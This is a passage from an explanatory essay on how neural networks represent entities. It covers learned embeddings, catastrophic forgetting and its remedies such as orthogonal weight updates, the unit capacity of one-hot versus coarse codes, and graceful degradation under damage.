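Brugiapaglia and colleagues also proved that training can't get around this. Their proof swaps the patterns for Y and Z wherever they occur as the second letter. The training words contain neither letter, so the swap doesn't change the training set. If all letter patterns are orthogonal and equally long, the swap is a reflection that leaves every other letter in place. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, works the same way on the reflected problem as on the original,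 as long as the random starting weights favour no direction. The ratings of YY and YZ therefore have the same probability distribution, and any difference between them in a single run is due to chance. *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (D'Inverno, Brugiapaglia and Ravanelli, 2023) extended the result to networks that process graphs.

The three-unit code succeeded even though its overlaps were random and unrelated to similarity between letters. Y was a new combination of units that the network had already trained on as parts of other letters, so the network could have learned partial rules, such as "if this unit is active for the first letter, it should be active for the second", and applied them to Y. This looks like composition in the sense of the first section.

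Networks can also generalise in this way without overlap. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) discusses a task from the psychologist Gary Marcus in which a network has to copy a row of binary digits. People naturally apply the same copying operation at every position, but a standard network has a separate set of weights for each position and nothing that makes them agree. A designer can make all positions share one weight, so that training at one position trains them all. Similarly, in the letter task, a unit that computes the inner product of the two letters' one-hot patterns gives 1 for YY and 0 for YZ, even if it was never trained on either letter. The impossibility proof applies to networks that have to learn the comparison from examples.

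### Learning the overlap from one-hot inputs

A designer who fixes the patterns in advance has to guess which overlaps will be useful. The usual solution is to give the network a one-hot input and let it learn its own patterns in the next layer. Only one input unit is active at a time, so the net inputs to that layer are just the weights leaving the active unit. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, write this as

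e = xE

where x is a one-hot row and E is a table of weights with one row per word. Multiplying by x picks out one row, and that row is called the word's embedding. Because the inputs are orthogonal, no two words have to resemble each other at the start, and training can create whatever overlap between their embeddings reduces the error.

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes an early demonstration, a network that completed facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same structure. The input was a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and the output was the person or people who completed the fact. The input layer had 24 one-hot units for people and 12 for relationships. Each group fed its own layer of six units, so the 24 orthogonal patterns for people had to fit into six dimensions, where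 they can't all stay orthogonal. Both six-unit layers fed a layer of 12 units, followed by another layer of six and then 24 output units, one per person.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the family trees and tested it on the other four. He did this twice, with different random starting weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight test answers are a small sample, but the learned weights help explain them. One of the six units for people mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another represented the generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third represented the branch of the family. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the same position, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other.

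None of the six units represented the person's sex. According to Hinton, this is because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the first person's sex did not help predict it. The learned overlaps reflect what is useful for the task, as expected from the error formula above. In all four test cases, they also made the network slightly activate the answer's counterpart in the wrong family.

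Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how such overlaps form over time in a network with one hidden layer and no activation function. If the network learns a new property of item i by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property, its output for another item j is

(hⱼ·hᵢ) / (hᵢ·hᵢ)

where h is an item's hidden pattern. For the five-unit apes, this gives 1/2, as in the table. In Saxe and colleagues' networks, however, the hidden patterns themselves change during training. Starting from small random weights, the network first learns the distinctions that account for most of the data, and finer ones later.

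Suppose the network is learning that canaries and salmon both move, that only canaries fly and that only salmon swim. Early on, it has mostly learned what they share, so their hidden patterns are almost the same and a new fact about canaries spreads almost fully to salmon. By the end of training, the formula gives 0.27. Saxe and colleagues compare this with experiments in which young children extend a new fact about one animal to distantly related ones, while older children extend it only to close relatives.

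Learned embeddings help with new facts only when the entities appeared in training, as every person in the family trees did. An entity that never appears keeps its random starting embedding. Likewise, the trainable layer after the input did not help the one-hot networks in the letter experiment with Y.

### From word vectors to embedding tables

In 2003, Bengio, Ducharme, Vincent and Jauvin applied the same arrangement to ordinary text in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. Their network looked up a learned vector for each of the preceding words and used these vectors to predict the next word. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, training on a sentence about a cat also raises the probability of the corresponding sentence about a dog. Ten years later, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced word2vec, which kept little of the network except the vectors and trained them by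 predicting a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. It was fast enough to train on billions of words, and words used in similar contexts ended up with similar vectors.

Current language models start with such a table, which has one row for each token (a word or a piece of one). In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Its table has 49,152 rows of 2,048 numbers, about 5.6% of all parameters. At most 2,048 of those rows could be orthogonal to each other, so some rows must overlap.

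### What happens without learned embeddings

Researchers can measure what the learned overlaps contribute by freezing the embedding table at its initial values while the rest of the network trains. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) did this for a task that requires combining facts. They trained a Transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models, to memorise the links of a graph in which many separate paths lead out from one central node. For some paths, the model also learned to name the first node on the way to a given endpoint. It then had to do the same for endpoints whose complete paths it had never seen, which seems to require following up to ten memorised links backwards without writing down the steps.

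With trainable embeddings, the model did this on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, in some cases with 100% accuracy. Nodes on the same path acquired similar embeddings, even if they never occurred together in training, so the model could pick the first node whose embedding best matched the endpoint's. With frozen embeddings, the same model still failed after 50,000 passes through the data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this result preliminary. In smaller tests, networks with frozen embeddings easily memorised the individual links. Random vectors in a wide layer are nearly orthogonal, so nearly orthogonal codes seem adequate for storing separate facts but poor for combining them.

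It is an open question why the useful overlap appears. On tiny graphs, a wide network could store the links with unrelated embeddings after two training steps, while the organised arrangement took about a hundred. Training on single links still produced the organised arrangement, even though nothing in that task rewards it. But in one small network with larger initial embeddings and a low learning rate, the embeddings stayed orthogonal.

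Yang and colleagues study diffusion language models, which add random noise to word embeddings and learn to recover the text. They found that training the embeddings produced the largest gain in predicting text and also gave the embeddings an organised structure. This structure matters because it determines which words the noise makes hard to tell apart.

Ordinary language models don't add this kind of noise. A frozen one-hot code can't serve as a comparison in these models, because such a code followed by a trainable layer is equivalent to a learned embedding table.

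Bochkov compared ordinary language models that learn a table of token codes with models that use fixed codes, whose overlaps were arbitrary rather than orthogonal patterns. Each fixed code had 16 bits. In most versions it was the token's vocabulary number in binary, repeated 128 times to fill the layer. As with the binary numbers in the first section, the overlap between two tokens depends on the notation, not on what they mean. After equal amounts of training, the model with a learned table correctly predicted the last word of a passage 47.7% of the time on LAMBADA, a standard test, while four fixed-code versions scored between 42.3% and 44.5%. The gap was smaller on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, at 72.7% against 70.5% to 71.5%. One fixed-code version had an extra layer block to make up for most of the missing parameters, but it still scored lower than the learned-table model on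 both tests.

Each of these large models was trained only once, so some of the differences may be chance. In a smaller study with three runs per version, the fixed codes had slightly lower perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The plain binary code averaged 2.36 and the learned table 2.44. Bochkov's earlier *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) found that a model can learn from frozen images of random noise, one per token, though much more slowly. An input code therefore has to make tokens distinguishable, but it doesn't have to make similar tokens overlap, because the later layers can learn to do that. Learning the overlaps in the table itself seems to make this easier for the later layers, at least in the larger models.

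## Why learning one thing after another erases overlapping knowledge

The networks in the previous section learned all their facts together, revisiting each one many times. If a network instead learns one set of facts and then a second without revisiting the first, the overlap that helps it generalise can erase most of what it learned from the first set. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

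### How learning one item changes the answer for another

When the delta rule corrects the output for item B, it adds a multiple of B's input to the weights. The output for item A is the inner product of those weights with A's input, so it changes by

learning rate × error on B × (x_B·x_A)

Learning B does not change the network's output for A if the two inputs are orthogonal, or if the network already gives the right answer for B. Otherwise, the change grows with both the overlap between the inputs and the error on B.

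In the earlier delta-rule example, with inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and targets 1 and −1, a single correction for the second item cut the output for the first from 1 to 0.04. A smaller learning rate only delays this loss. While the network trains only on the second item, every step moves the weights along (0.6, 0.8), and the steps must add up to the same total change to eliminate the error. When training alternated between the two items, the weights approached values that produce both targets.

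The layer therefore had room for both items. In Hopfield networks, interference becomes serious as the network fills up, but here a single new item can cause serious interference in a network that is far from full. French (1991) called this "crosstalk with a vengeance" in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*.

In a network with hidden layers, the same thing happens at every layer. *Generative Feature Replay with Orthogonal Weight Modification for Continual Learning* (2020) points out that the deviations accumulate from one layer to the next. Updating the lower weights also changes the hidden patterns of old items, so the upper weights receive patterns they were never trained on.

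### Addition facts and word lists

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe the problem could be, using a network that learned simple arithmetic. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes their network as having 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units in a group of twelve, so consecutive digits shared two units. If one further unit marked the operation, 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 shared six of their seven active input units but needed different answers.

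McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on sums containing a 1 until it had learned them all, then on sums containing a 2. After one pass through the second set, it got only 57% of the first set right, and after two passes 30%. After 15 trials it got none right, according to French's (1999) review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*.

In a second experiment, McCloskey and Cohen gave their network a task similar to one that Barnes and Underwood had given people in 1959. The volunteers learned a list of pairs, each made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. The network had extra input units to indicate which list it should recall. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) report in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* that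 people still recalled more than half of the first list once they had stopped improving on the second, while the network lost almost all of the first list before it got any item on the second right.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that learn to reproduce their input as their output. Such a network can recognise an item by how closely its output matches the input. Ratcliff also found that more learning could make the networks worse at telling studied items from new ones. French's review describes an extreme version of this problem, which Sharkey and Sharkey analysed in 1995. A network that has learned to copy enough patterns will copy any pattern, so it recognises new items as if it had studied them.

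Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the arithmetic experiment and saw the same collapse, from 16 correct answers out of 16 to an average of 8.6 after one pass and 2.8 after five. But they found that much of the lost knowledge was easy to recover. After 40 passes through the second set, the network got 12.5% of the first set right. Three passes of retraining raised this to 86.3%, and five to 97.5%, faster than the network learned comparable sums for the first time. They concluded that the problem came mainly from a rigid training schedule that no child would follow. Their result shows that a network can give a wrong answer while its weights still hold some trace of the right one, although French notes in his review that some of the forgetting in later studies was deeper.

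### Making hidden patterns overlap less

French argued in 1991 that overlap between hidden patterns caused the forgetting, and measured it by taking the smaller of two patterns' activations at each unit and averaging over the units. For (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2), this gives 0.3. The measure differs from the inner product, but when activations can't be negative, each is zero exactly when the patterns share no active unit.

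To reduce this overlap, French added a procedure called activation sharpening to ordinary training. For each item, the network:

1. computes the hidden pattern;
2. moves the k most active units a fraction α of the way towards 1, and all the others the same fraction of the way towards 0;
3. treats the difference between the old and the sharpened pattern as an error, and adjusts the weights into the hidden layer to reduce it;
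4. carries out a normal training step on the output.

With α = 0.2 and k = 1, the pattern (0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3) becomes (0.76, 0.4, 0.32, 0.24). After many repetitions, each item has a few strongly active units. The outgoing weights of nearly silent units hardly change, so a new item mostly disturbs old items that share its strongly active units.

French tested this on a network with eight units in each layer. It learned eleven associations, then a twelfth, and then relearned one of the original eleven. The table gives the average number of training cycles that relearning took over twenty runs:

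| Units sharpened (k) | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

French suggested choosing the smallest k that gives every item a distinct set of active units. With eight hidden units, k = 1 allows only 8 sets, too few for eleven associations, while k = 2 allows 28. Larger values make the patterns overlap more. However, French measured how quickly the network recovered, and it still performed poorly on the old association when first tested.

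French expected sharpening to reduce the network's ability to generalise, but did not measure the effect. The 1999 review reports that later work on sparse hidden codes found poorer generalisation to new examples and poorer discrimination.

Reducing every overlap is unnecessary, since overlap does no harm between items that need the same answer. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a workshop summary, describes a later method of French's that separates the hidden patterns of successive items according to how much their targets differ. Another remedy reduces the error on new items instead of the overlap. McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that catastrophic interference disappeared if they first trained the network on a random sample from a domain with strong regularities. The network could then largely predict new items from the same domain, so learning them required only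 small weight changes.

### A fast memory beside a slow one

McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain uses both kinds of code. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns that capture what experiences have in common. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, quickly stores individual experiences as well-separated patterns. It later reactivates these patterns so that the neocortex can learn each experience gradually, mixed with others.

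McClelland and colleagues illustrated the need for mixing new facts with old ones using a network that had learned about eight kinds of plants and animals, then had to learn that penguins are birds that swim and can't fly. When trained on penguins alone, the network learned quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, while those about other birds became much worse. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, at the same learning rate, the network learned about penguins far more slowly but with very little interference.

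Damage to the hippocampus erases recent memories and tends to spare old ones, which fits the proposed transfer. In two studies of rats, hippocampal damage within a day of an experience reduced memory of it to chance, while the same damage some time later did much less harm. The delay should not have mattered if the memory had stayed in one place.

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, updated the theory and described the separation in more detail. In pattern separation, the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, selects a distinct set of cells in the neighbouring area CA3 for each experience, even when two experiences are very similar. Connections among the selected cells then strengthen, so part of the pattern can later reactivate the rest. An animal that met a lion at a watering hole can therefore recall the lion when it sees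 the place again.

Recordings from rodents at rest show such reactivation, with sequences of cells firing about twenty times faster than during the original experience. Disrupting this reactivation impairs the transfer to longer-term memory. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that the separated patterns have a drawback, because they do not capture what different experiences have in common.

### Page's objections

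Researchers often cite the theory in support of distributed codes in the neocortex, because it seems to explain how they could survive new learning. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, disputes this. Page calls a code "localist" if every familiar item has at least one unit that responds most strongly to it. Other units may respond too, so the patterns need not be orthogonal.

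Page's first objection is that even if overlapping codes need a fast-learning hippocampus and a slow-learning neocortex, finding both in the brain doesn't show that the neocortex uses such codes. A localist system might also learn slowly, because it has to average over many examples. Page had built a localist network that recognised happy faces, and it had to learn slowly which features of a face matter.

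The second objection is that the neocortex cannot check its own answers when it rehearses what it already knows, or as Page puts it, "cortex cannot mark its own homework." Error-correcting learning needs a target that differs from the current output. The hippocampus can supply that target for a new association. For an old association that only the neocortex stores, the only available target is the neocortex's current output, so there is no error to correct.

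One way to reduce this forgetting is to record the network's old outputs before new training changes them. In 1995, Anthony Robins fed random inputs to a trained network, stored the outputs, and mixed these artificial pairs with the new items during later training. This reduced forgetting considerably, though less than rehearsing the original items would have. Page objects that random inputs cannot sample an arbitrary mapping, such as the one from faces to names, well enough to protect it, and that the brain would have to export a fresh set of artificial pairs whenever it learned something new. The objection has less force for facts that people keep encountering, because experience supplies the target again, than for the name of someone they haven't seen in ten years.

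Page also cites evidence that the neocortex can learn quickly. In a 2014 study, a few patients with damage around the hippocampus learned names for unfamiliar pictures in as few as three trials and still knew them the next day. When they learned a second name for the same picture five minutes later, they remembered neither name. That looks like strong interference, but simple overwriting should have spared the second name, so the study doesn't clearly support either side.

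### Updates that leave old answers alone

Overlapping codes can also avoid interference if the network changes the direction of its updates. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, call their version orthogonal weight modification. Before applying an update, the network multiplies it by the matrix

P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ

where the columns of A are the inputs it has already learned, I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. With α = 0, this removes every part of the update that could affect the output for an earlier input.

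In the two-unit example, the first input is (1, 0), so P turns the second input, (0.6, 0.8), into (0, 0.8). To lower the second output from 0.6 to −1, the weights now have to move from (1, 0) to (1, −2). The network reaches this joint solution after seeing each item once, whereas alternating training only approaches it gradually.

Unlike sharpening, orthogonal updates keep the generalisation that overlap provides. In the five-unit ape example from the previous section, the network learns that chimpanzees like onions and that gibbons and orangutans don't. If it learns each fact fully before the next, ordinary updates leave chimpanzees at 0.63 instead of 1. With orthogonal updates, all three facts stay exact and gorillas get 0.25, the same as when the network trains on all three facts together. For a single layer that starts from zero weights, orthogonal updates and joint training always reach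 the same result if the inputs are linearly independent.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on large sets of images, with a classifier that learned one category at a time from the outputs of an already trained image network:

| Task | All categories together | One at a time, orthogonal updates | One at a time, ordinary updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kinds of image (ImageNet) | 78.3% | 75.2% | 4.3% |
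| 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters | 97.5% | 93.5% | 35.9% |

The image network stayed fixed while the classifier learned, so these results do not show that a deep network can protect its own changing hidden patterns equally well.

With orthogonal updates alone, a network can't learn two answers to the same input, as it must with the word lists, because the updates protect that input's direction once the first answer is learned. Zeng and colleagues got around this by adding a layer that multiplies each unit's activation by a random number between 0 and 1, using different numbers for each task, so the same face produces a different pattern in each task. The cosine between two such patterns is about 0.75, so they are far from orthogonal, but they are linearly independent, which is enough for the network to learn a separate answer for each. With this layer, one classifier learned 40 facial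 attributes in sequence, almost as accurately as 40 classifiers trained together.

In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) apply the same principle to all the weights of a deep network at once. For a sample of old examples, they store the gradient of the network's output, which is the direction in weight space that changes that output most. They then remove the parts of each new update that lie along these directions. For a single linear output unit, the gradient is the input, so the method reduces to the one above with α = 0. In a deep network the protection is only approximate, because the gradients change as the weights move, and large learning rates make the approximation worse.

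The main test used five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. After training on the five versions in turn, an ordinary network classified 60.6% of the first version correctly, and a network with orthogonal updates classified 79.5%. A network trained on all the data together reached 93.2%. A competing method that stored 200 old examples instead of gradients reached 85.5% on the first version, but performed about as well as orthogonal updates across all five.

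### Where these methods run out of room

Each linearly independent input that a layer protects removes one direction in which it can still learn. After two items, our two-unit layer has none left, so a third item can't change the weights. Zeng and colleagues measure a layer's remaining capacity by the rank of P, the number of independent directions still open. When the old inputs span the whole layer, the rank is zero. They suggest adding layers or increasing α. Increasing α reopens the protected directions a little but causes some forgetting. Even when free directions remain, a new input that closely resembles an old one takes large weight changes to learn. If their overlap is 0.99, only 2% of the new input's squared length lies in a free direction.

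*Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces*, a 2020 paper, divides the space of the last hidden layer in advance, so that each task gets directions orthogonal to those of the other tasks. Adding more tasks than planned requires a larger matrix, and the updates for different tasks become less orthogonal the further a layer is from the last one.

Memory is a more immediate limit for orthogonal gradient descent. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, a 2026 paper, notes that storage and computation grow with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. Farajtabar and colleagues' small network had about 90,000 weights, so storing 200 gradients per task takes 18 million numbers, over a hundred times the number of pixels in 200 digit images. A language model with 1.8 billion weights would need 1.8 billion numbers for each gradient.

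Language models therefore need a more compact record of what to protect. *O-Edit* (2024) uses orthogonal subspaces to edit a language model repeatedly without each edit disturbing the last. Another approach uses low-rank adapters, which leave a weight matrix W frozen and train a small correction BA. A picks out a few directions of the input, and B turns them into changes in the output. O-LoRA, which Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each task its own adapter and penalises overlap between the directions in its A and those of earlier adapters. A layer with 2,048 inputs can hold at most 256 fully orthogonal adapters with eight directions each. Even when the adapters are fully orthogonal, an input from an old task may have a component along a new adapter's directions, in which case the new adapter still changes the output for that input.

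Fully protecting what a network has learned also preserves its mistakes. The 2026 paper *Orthogonal Weight Modification Enhances Learning Scalability and Convergence Efficiency without Gradient Backpropagation* points out that earlier orthogonal methods could not relearn or adjust old tasks. Its method groups the inputs into clusters and protects the main directions of every category except the one it is training. The network can then revise what it learned about that category, but the other categories still use up some of the layer's capacity.

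## How many units each kind of code needs, and what damage does to it

A layer that gives each entity its own unit can represent only as many entities as it has units. If each unit is either on or off, n units can form 2ⁿ patterns, or about a million for 20 units. Needing fewer units is one of the oldest arguments for distributed codes. How many fewer a network needs depends on what the next layer has to do with the patterns and on how many entities are present at once.

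One-hot codes are most wasteful when entities are combinations of parts. The example in Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* is a big yellow Volkswagen. With 5 sizes, 10 colours and 100 makes of car, a one-hot code needs 5,000 units, while a code with one unit per feature needs 115.

A one-hot code also needs a spare unit for every new concept, and that unit must already have suitable connections. In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues imagined a million units, each connected to 10,000 others chosen at random. The chance that at least one unit is connected to all six units in a particular set is one in a million. A distributed code can represent the new concept with the units it already uses, by changing many weights slightly. The difficulty is finding a pattern that has roughly the right effects, because a badly chosen one needs large weight changes that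 disrupt other knowledge.

### What a single unit can pick out

Suppose a threshold unit in the next layer has to respond to some entities and ignore the rest. With a one-hot code for sixteen entities, it can pick out any of the 65,536 possible sets. If the same sixteen entities share four on–off units, as in Thorpe's highly distributed code, it can pick out only 1,882 of those sets, less than 3%.

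Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, proved a precise estimate for large layers. The number of sets that one threshold unit can pick out from the patterns of n on–off units has a base-2 logarithm of about

n² − log₂(n!) + 1

With 100 units, it takes about 9,476 bits to specify a set of patterns that a single unit can pick out. Specifying an arbitrary set of patterns takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits, or about 10³⁰. Almost all divisions of the patterns are therefore beyond a single unit, and a network that needs one of them has to add another layer.

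An advantage of this restriction is that fewer examples are needed to determine a unit's responses, because there are fewer possibilities to rule out. Xie also proved that, in a large layer of n units, about 2n well-chosen examples are enough on average to distinguish one threshold unit's responses from all the alternatives. With 100 units, about 200 examples determine the response to all 10³⁰ patterns. With a one-hot code, the unit needs an example for every entity.

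### Coarse coding

Suppose a layer of on–off units has to represent the position of a dot in a square. Each unit could cover a small zone that doesn't overlap with the others, or a large zone that does, so that each dot switches on many units. In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues call the second option coarse coding and show that it can locate the dot more accurately with the same number of units.

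They measured accuracy by moving the dot along a straight line and counting the different patterns it produces. The pattern changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone. If 100 units divide a square with sides of length 1 into a 10 by 10 grid of small zones, the dot produces 10 patterns on its way across. If the zones are instead 100 circles of radius 0.2, centred at random points, the dot passes through every circle whose centre is within 0.2 of its path. About 40 of the centres lie in this strip, which is 0.4 wide, so the pattern changes about 80 times (ignoring the edges of the square).

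In a space with k dimensions, the centres that count lie in a cylinder around the path. Its cross-section has k − 1 dimensions, so its volume grows as the radius r to the power k − 1. For n units this gives

accuracy with overlapping zones ∝ n × rᵏ⁻¹

accuracy with one unit per small zone ∝ n^(1/k)

The difference is greatest in spaces with many dimensions. Describing a short edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers, and a million units with separate zones would distinguish only ten values of each. If the zones overlap, doubling their radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate without adding units.

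Larger zones help because they make each unit active more often. An on–off unit conveys at most one bit of information, when it is on half the time. In the 10 by 10 grid, each unit is on 1% of the time and conveys about 0.08 bits. With circles of radius 0.2, it is on about 13% of the time and conveys about 0.55 bits. Although each active unit then locates the dot less precisely, the combination locates it more precisely.

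A still simpler scheme uses one group of units for a dot's horizontal position and another for its vertical position. It fails when two dots are present, because the active units don't show which horizontal position goes with which vertical one (the binding problem).

Coarse coding has limits too, and Hinton and colleagues set out several:

- The features must be sparse. If several dots fall within the same zones, many different arrangements produce the same pattern. As a rough rule, the diameter of a zone should be about the distance between features that are present together.
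- Neighbours must need similar effects. Nearby dots switch on mostly the same units, so each has roughly the average of its neighbours' effects on the next layer. This suits most spatial tasks at a fine enough scale, and it sets an upper limit on the size of the zones.
- Coarseness tends to increase when one coarse code acts on another. Units in the same layer probably have to inhibit each other to prevent this.

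The benefit of wide zones also depends on how accuracy is measured. The 1986 chapter counts patterns, while *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, a theoretical study of brain cells, uses information theory. It concludes that in a space of limited size, narrower tuning is better in one and two dimensions, and that there is a best width in three or more. The 1986 formula also gives wide zones no advantage in one dimension, but it favors them in two.

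### When one-hot codes need fewer units

The same need for sparsity applies to symbols that have no position in any space. Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, studied memories that represent each symbol by an arbitrary set of units. Storing a symbol turns on all of its units, and a symbol counts as present if all of its units are on. Once enough symbols are stored, their units may include all the units of a symbol that was never stored, which Rosenfeld and Touretzky call a ghost.

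Suppose each of N units belongs to each pattern with probability s. After k symbols, a given unit is still off with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. A symbol outside the memory becomes a ghost unless at least one unit belongs to its pattern and is off, so the probability of a ghost for that symbol is

(1 − s(1 − s)ᵏ)ᴺ

This is smallest when s = 1/(k + 1), so the more symbols the memory has to hold at once, the fewer units each should use. With 1,000 units and a 1% chance that any ghost appears, the code can have about 31 trillion symbols if the memory holds 10 at a time, 730,000 if it holds 20, 1,900 if it holds 30 and 130 if it holds 40. A one-hot code with 1,000 units always has 1,000 symbols and never produces a ghost, so it is the better choice when the memory has to hold more than about 31 at a time.

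Rosenfeld and Touretzky checked the formula against DCPS, a network that Touretzky and Hinton had built to apply if-then rules. Its working memory used 2,000 units to represent 15,625 possible triples of letters. The chance of a ghost reached 1% at 48 stored triples, close to the 51 that the formula predicted. A one-hot code would have needed 15,625 units, but it could have held every triple at once.

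Most of this saving is possible even when stored symbols share no units. Rosenfeld and Touretzky also considered dividing the units into k separate slots, each holding one symbol in binary. Half the units in a slot hold the binary code and the other half hold its complement, which rules out ghosts. For 20 symbols in 1,000 units, this allows 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible symbols. But a symbol now has a different pattern in each slot, so the network has to search all the slots to detect it.

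### Linking words to unrelated meanings

Words are hard for distributed codes to handle because similar spellings often have unrelated meanings. A one-hot layer between spelling and meaning solves this problem by giving each word its own unit, whose outgoing weights can specify any meaning. Hinton and colleagues showed that a layer of units shared among words can also solve it.

In their scheme, the input units represent letters in particular positions, and the output units represent elements of meaning, called sememes. Each unit in between responds to a set of words, such as all those that start with the same letters, and sends input to every sememe in the meaning of any word in its set. A sememe becomes active only if it receives input from all the active word-set units. The correct sememes always meet this condition, because the presented word belongs to every active set. A wrong sememe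 meets it only if every active set contains some other word with that sememe.

The probability of such a false positive depends on three numbers. Let p be the proportion of words whose meaning includes the sememe, w the number of words in each set, and u the number of word-set units that each word activates. In one set, none of the other w − 1 words has the sememe with probability (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹. The probability that all u active units send it input anyway is

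f = (1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ

With one word per set, f is zero. In larger sets, each word belongs to u sets and each set contains w words, so the layer handles w/u words per unit. Here are some values for u = 20:

| Words in each set (w) | Words per unit (w/u) | f if p = 0.01 | f if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.055 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.72 |
| 80 | 4 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.995 |
| 160 | 8 | 0.01 | over 0.999 |

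Whether the scheme works depends mainly on how sparse the sememes are. At w = 40, the false-positive rate is about 2 in 10 billion if each sememe occurs in 1% of meanings, but 72% if each occurs in 10%. A false-positive rate of 0.01 is already too high, because with 1,000 sememes that each occur in 1% of meanings, a word would activate about 11 wrong sememes along with its roughly 10 correct ones. At w = 80, fewer than one word in a hundred would activate a wrong sememe, and the scheme would use a quarter of the units that a one-hot layer needs.

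The formula assumes that no connections are missing. It also leaves out two things that would reduce errors: training that adjusts individual weights, and connections among the sememes that favour familiar meanings. Hinton and colleagues included both in a simulation with 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 sememe units. The network learned 20 three-letter words, whose meanings were random sets of sememes, each included with probability 0.2. Sememes this common would cause many errors without training. For example, f would be about 0.24 if each word used ten of the shared units and each unit served ten words. After long training, the network produced exactly the right meaning 99.9% of the time.

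A one-hot layer would also have needed 20 units for 20 words, so this network saved no units. The simulation is more useful as evidence that shared units can learn an arbitrary mapping. It also let Hinton and colleagues study how damage affects such a layer.

### Losing a unit

If a one-hot layer for 20 words loses one unit, it always fails on one word and gets the other 19 right, an error rate of 5% if all words are equally common. When Hinton and colleagues removed one word-set unit from their network, it made slightly more errors on several words but typically didn't lose any word completely. It made 140 errors in 10,000 tests with a unit missing, a rate of 1.4%. Researchers call this gradual decline graceful degradation.

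In 83 of the 140 failures, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. The missing unit had distorted the input to the sememes, and the connections among the sememes then turned that input into the wrong familiar meaning. Hinton and colleagues compared this with deep dyslexia, a condition that can follow brain damage, in which someone might read "peach" aloud as "apricot". This error would be odd if each word had its own unit, since the reader gets close enough to "peach" to name a related fruit but can't say "peach" itself. A distributed code can produce such errors because a damaged pattern can still be partly right.

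Graceful degradation requires patterns that are spread over many units, but it doesn't require them to overlap, so a rotated code degrades gracefully too. Suppose a code has twenty orthogonal patterns over twenty units, with activations of plus or minus 1/√20. If one unit fails, each pattern's overlap with itself drops from 1 to 0.95, and its overlap with every other pattern changes from 0 to plus or minus 0.05. A network that chooses the stored pattern with the largest overlap will still identify all twenty. Exact linear recall of arbitrary targets is no longer possible, though, because nineteen units can't hold twenty linearly independent patterns.

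Duplicating the units of a one-hot code can protect it from damage. With two units per word, the network can lose either one and still represent the word, but 20 words then take 40 units.

### Recovery without practice

Hinton and colleagues also damaged the network by adding random noise to every weight into or out of the word-set units. Its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. (It started below 99.9% because they made it respond faster in this test.) When retrained, it improved much faster than it had from the same accuracy during its original training. When they left a few words out of the retraining, the network also made substantially fewer errors on those words, even though their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. They called this spontaneous recovery a qualitative signature of distributed representations, because in a network with a separate unit for each word,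 retraining some words would not repair the others.

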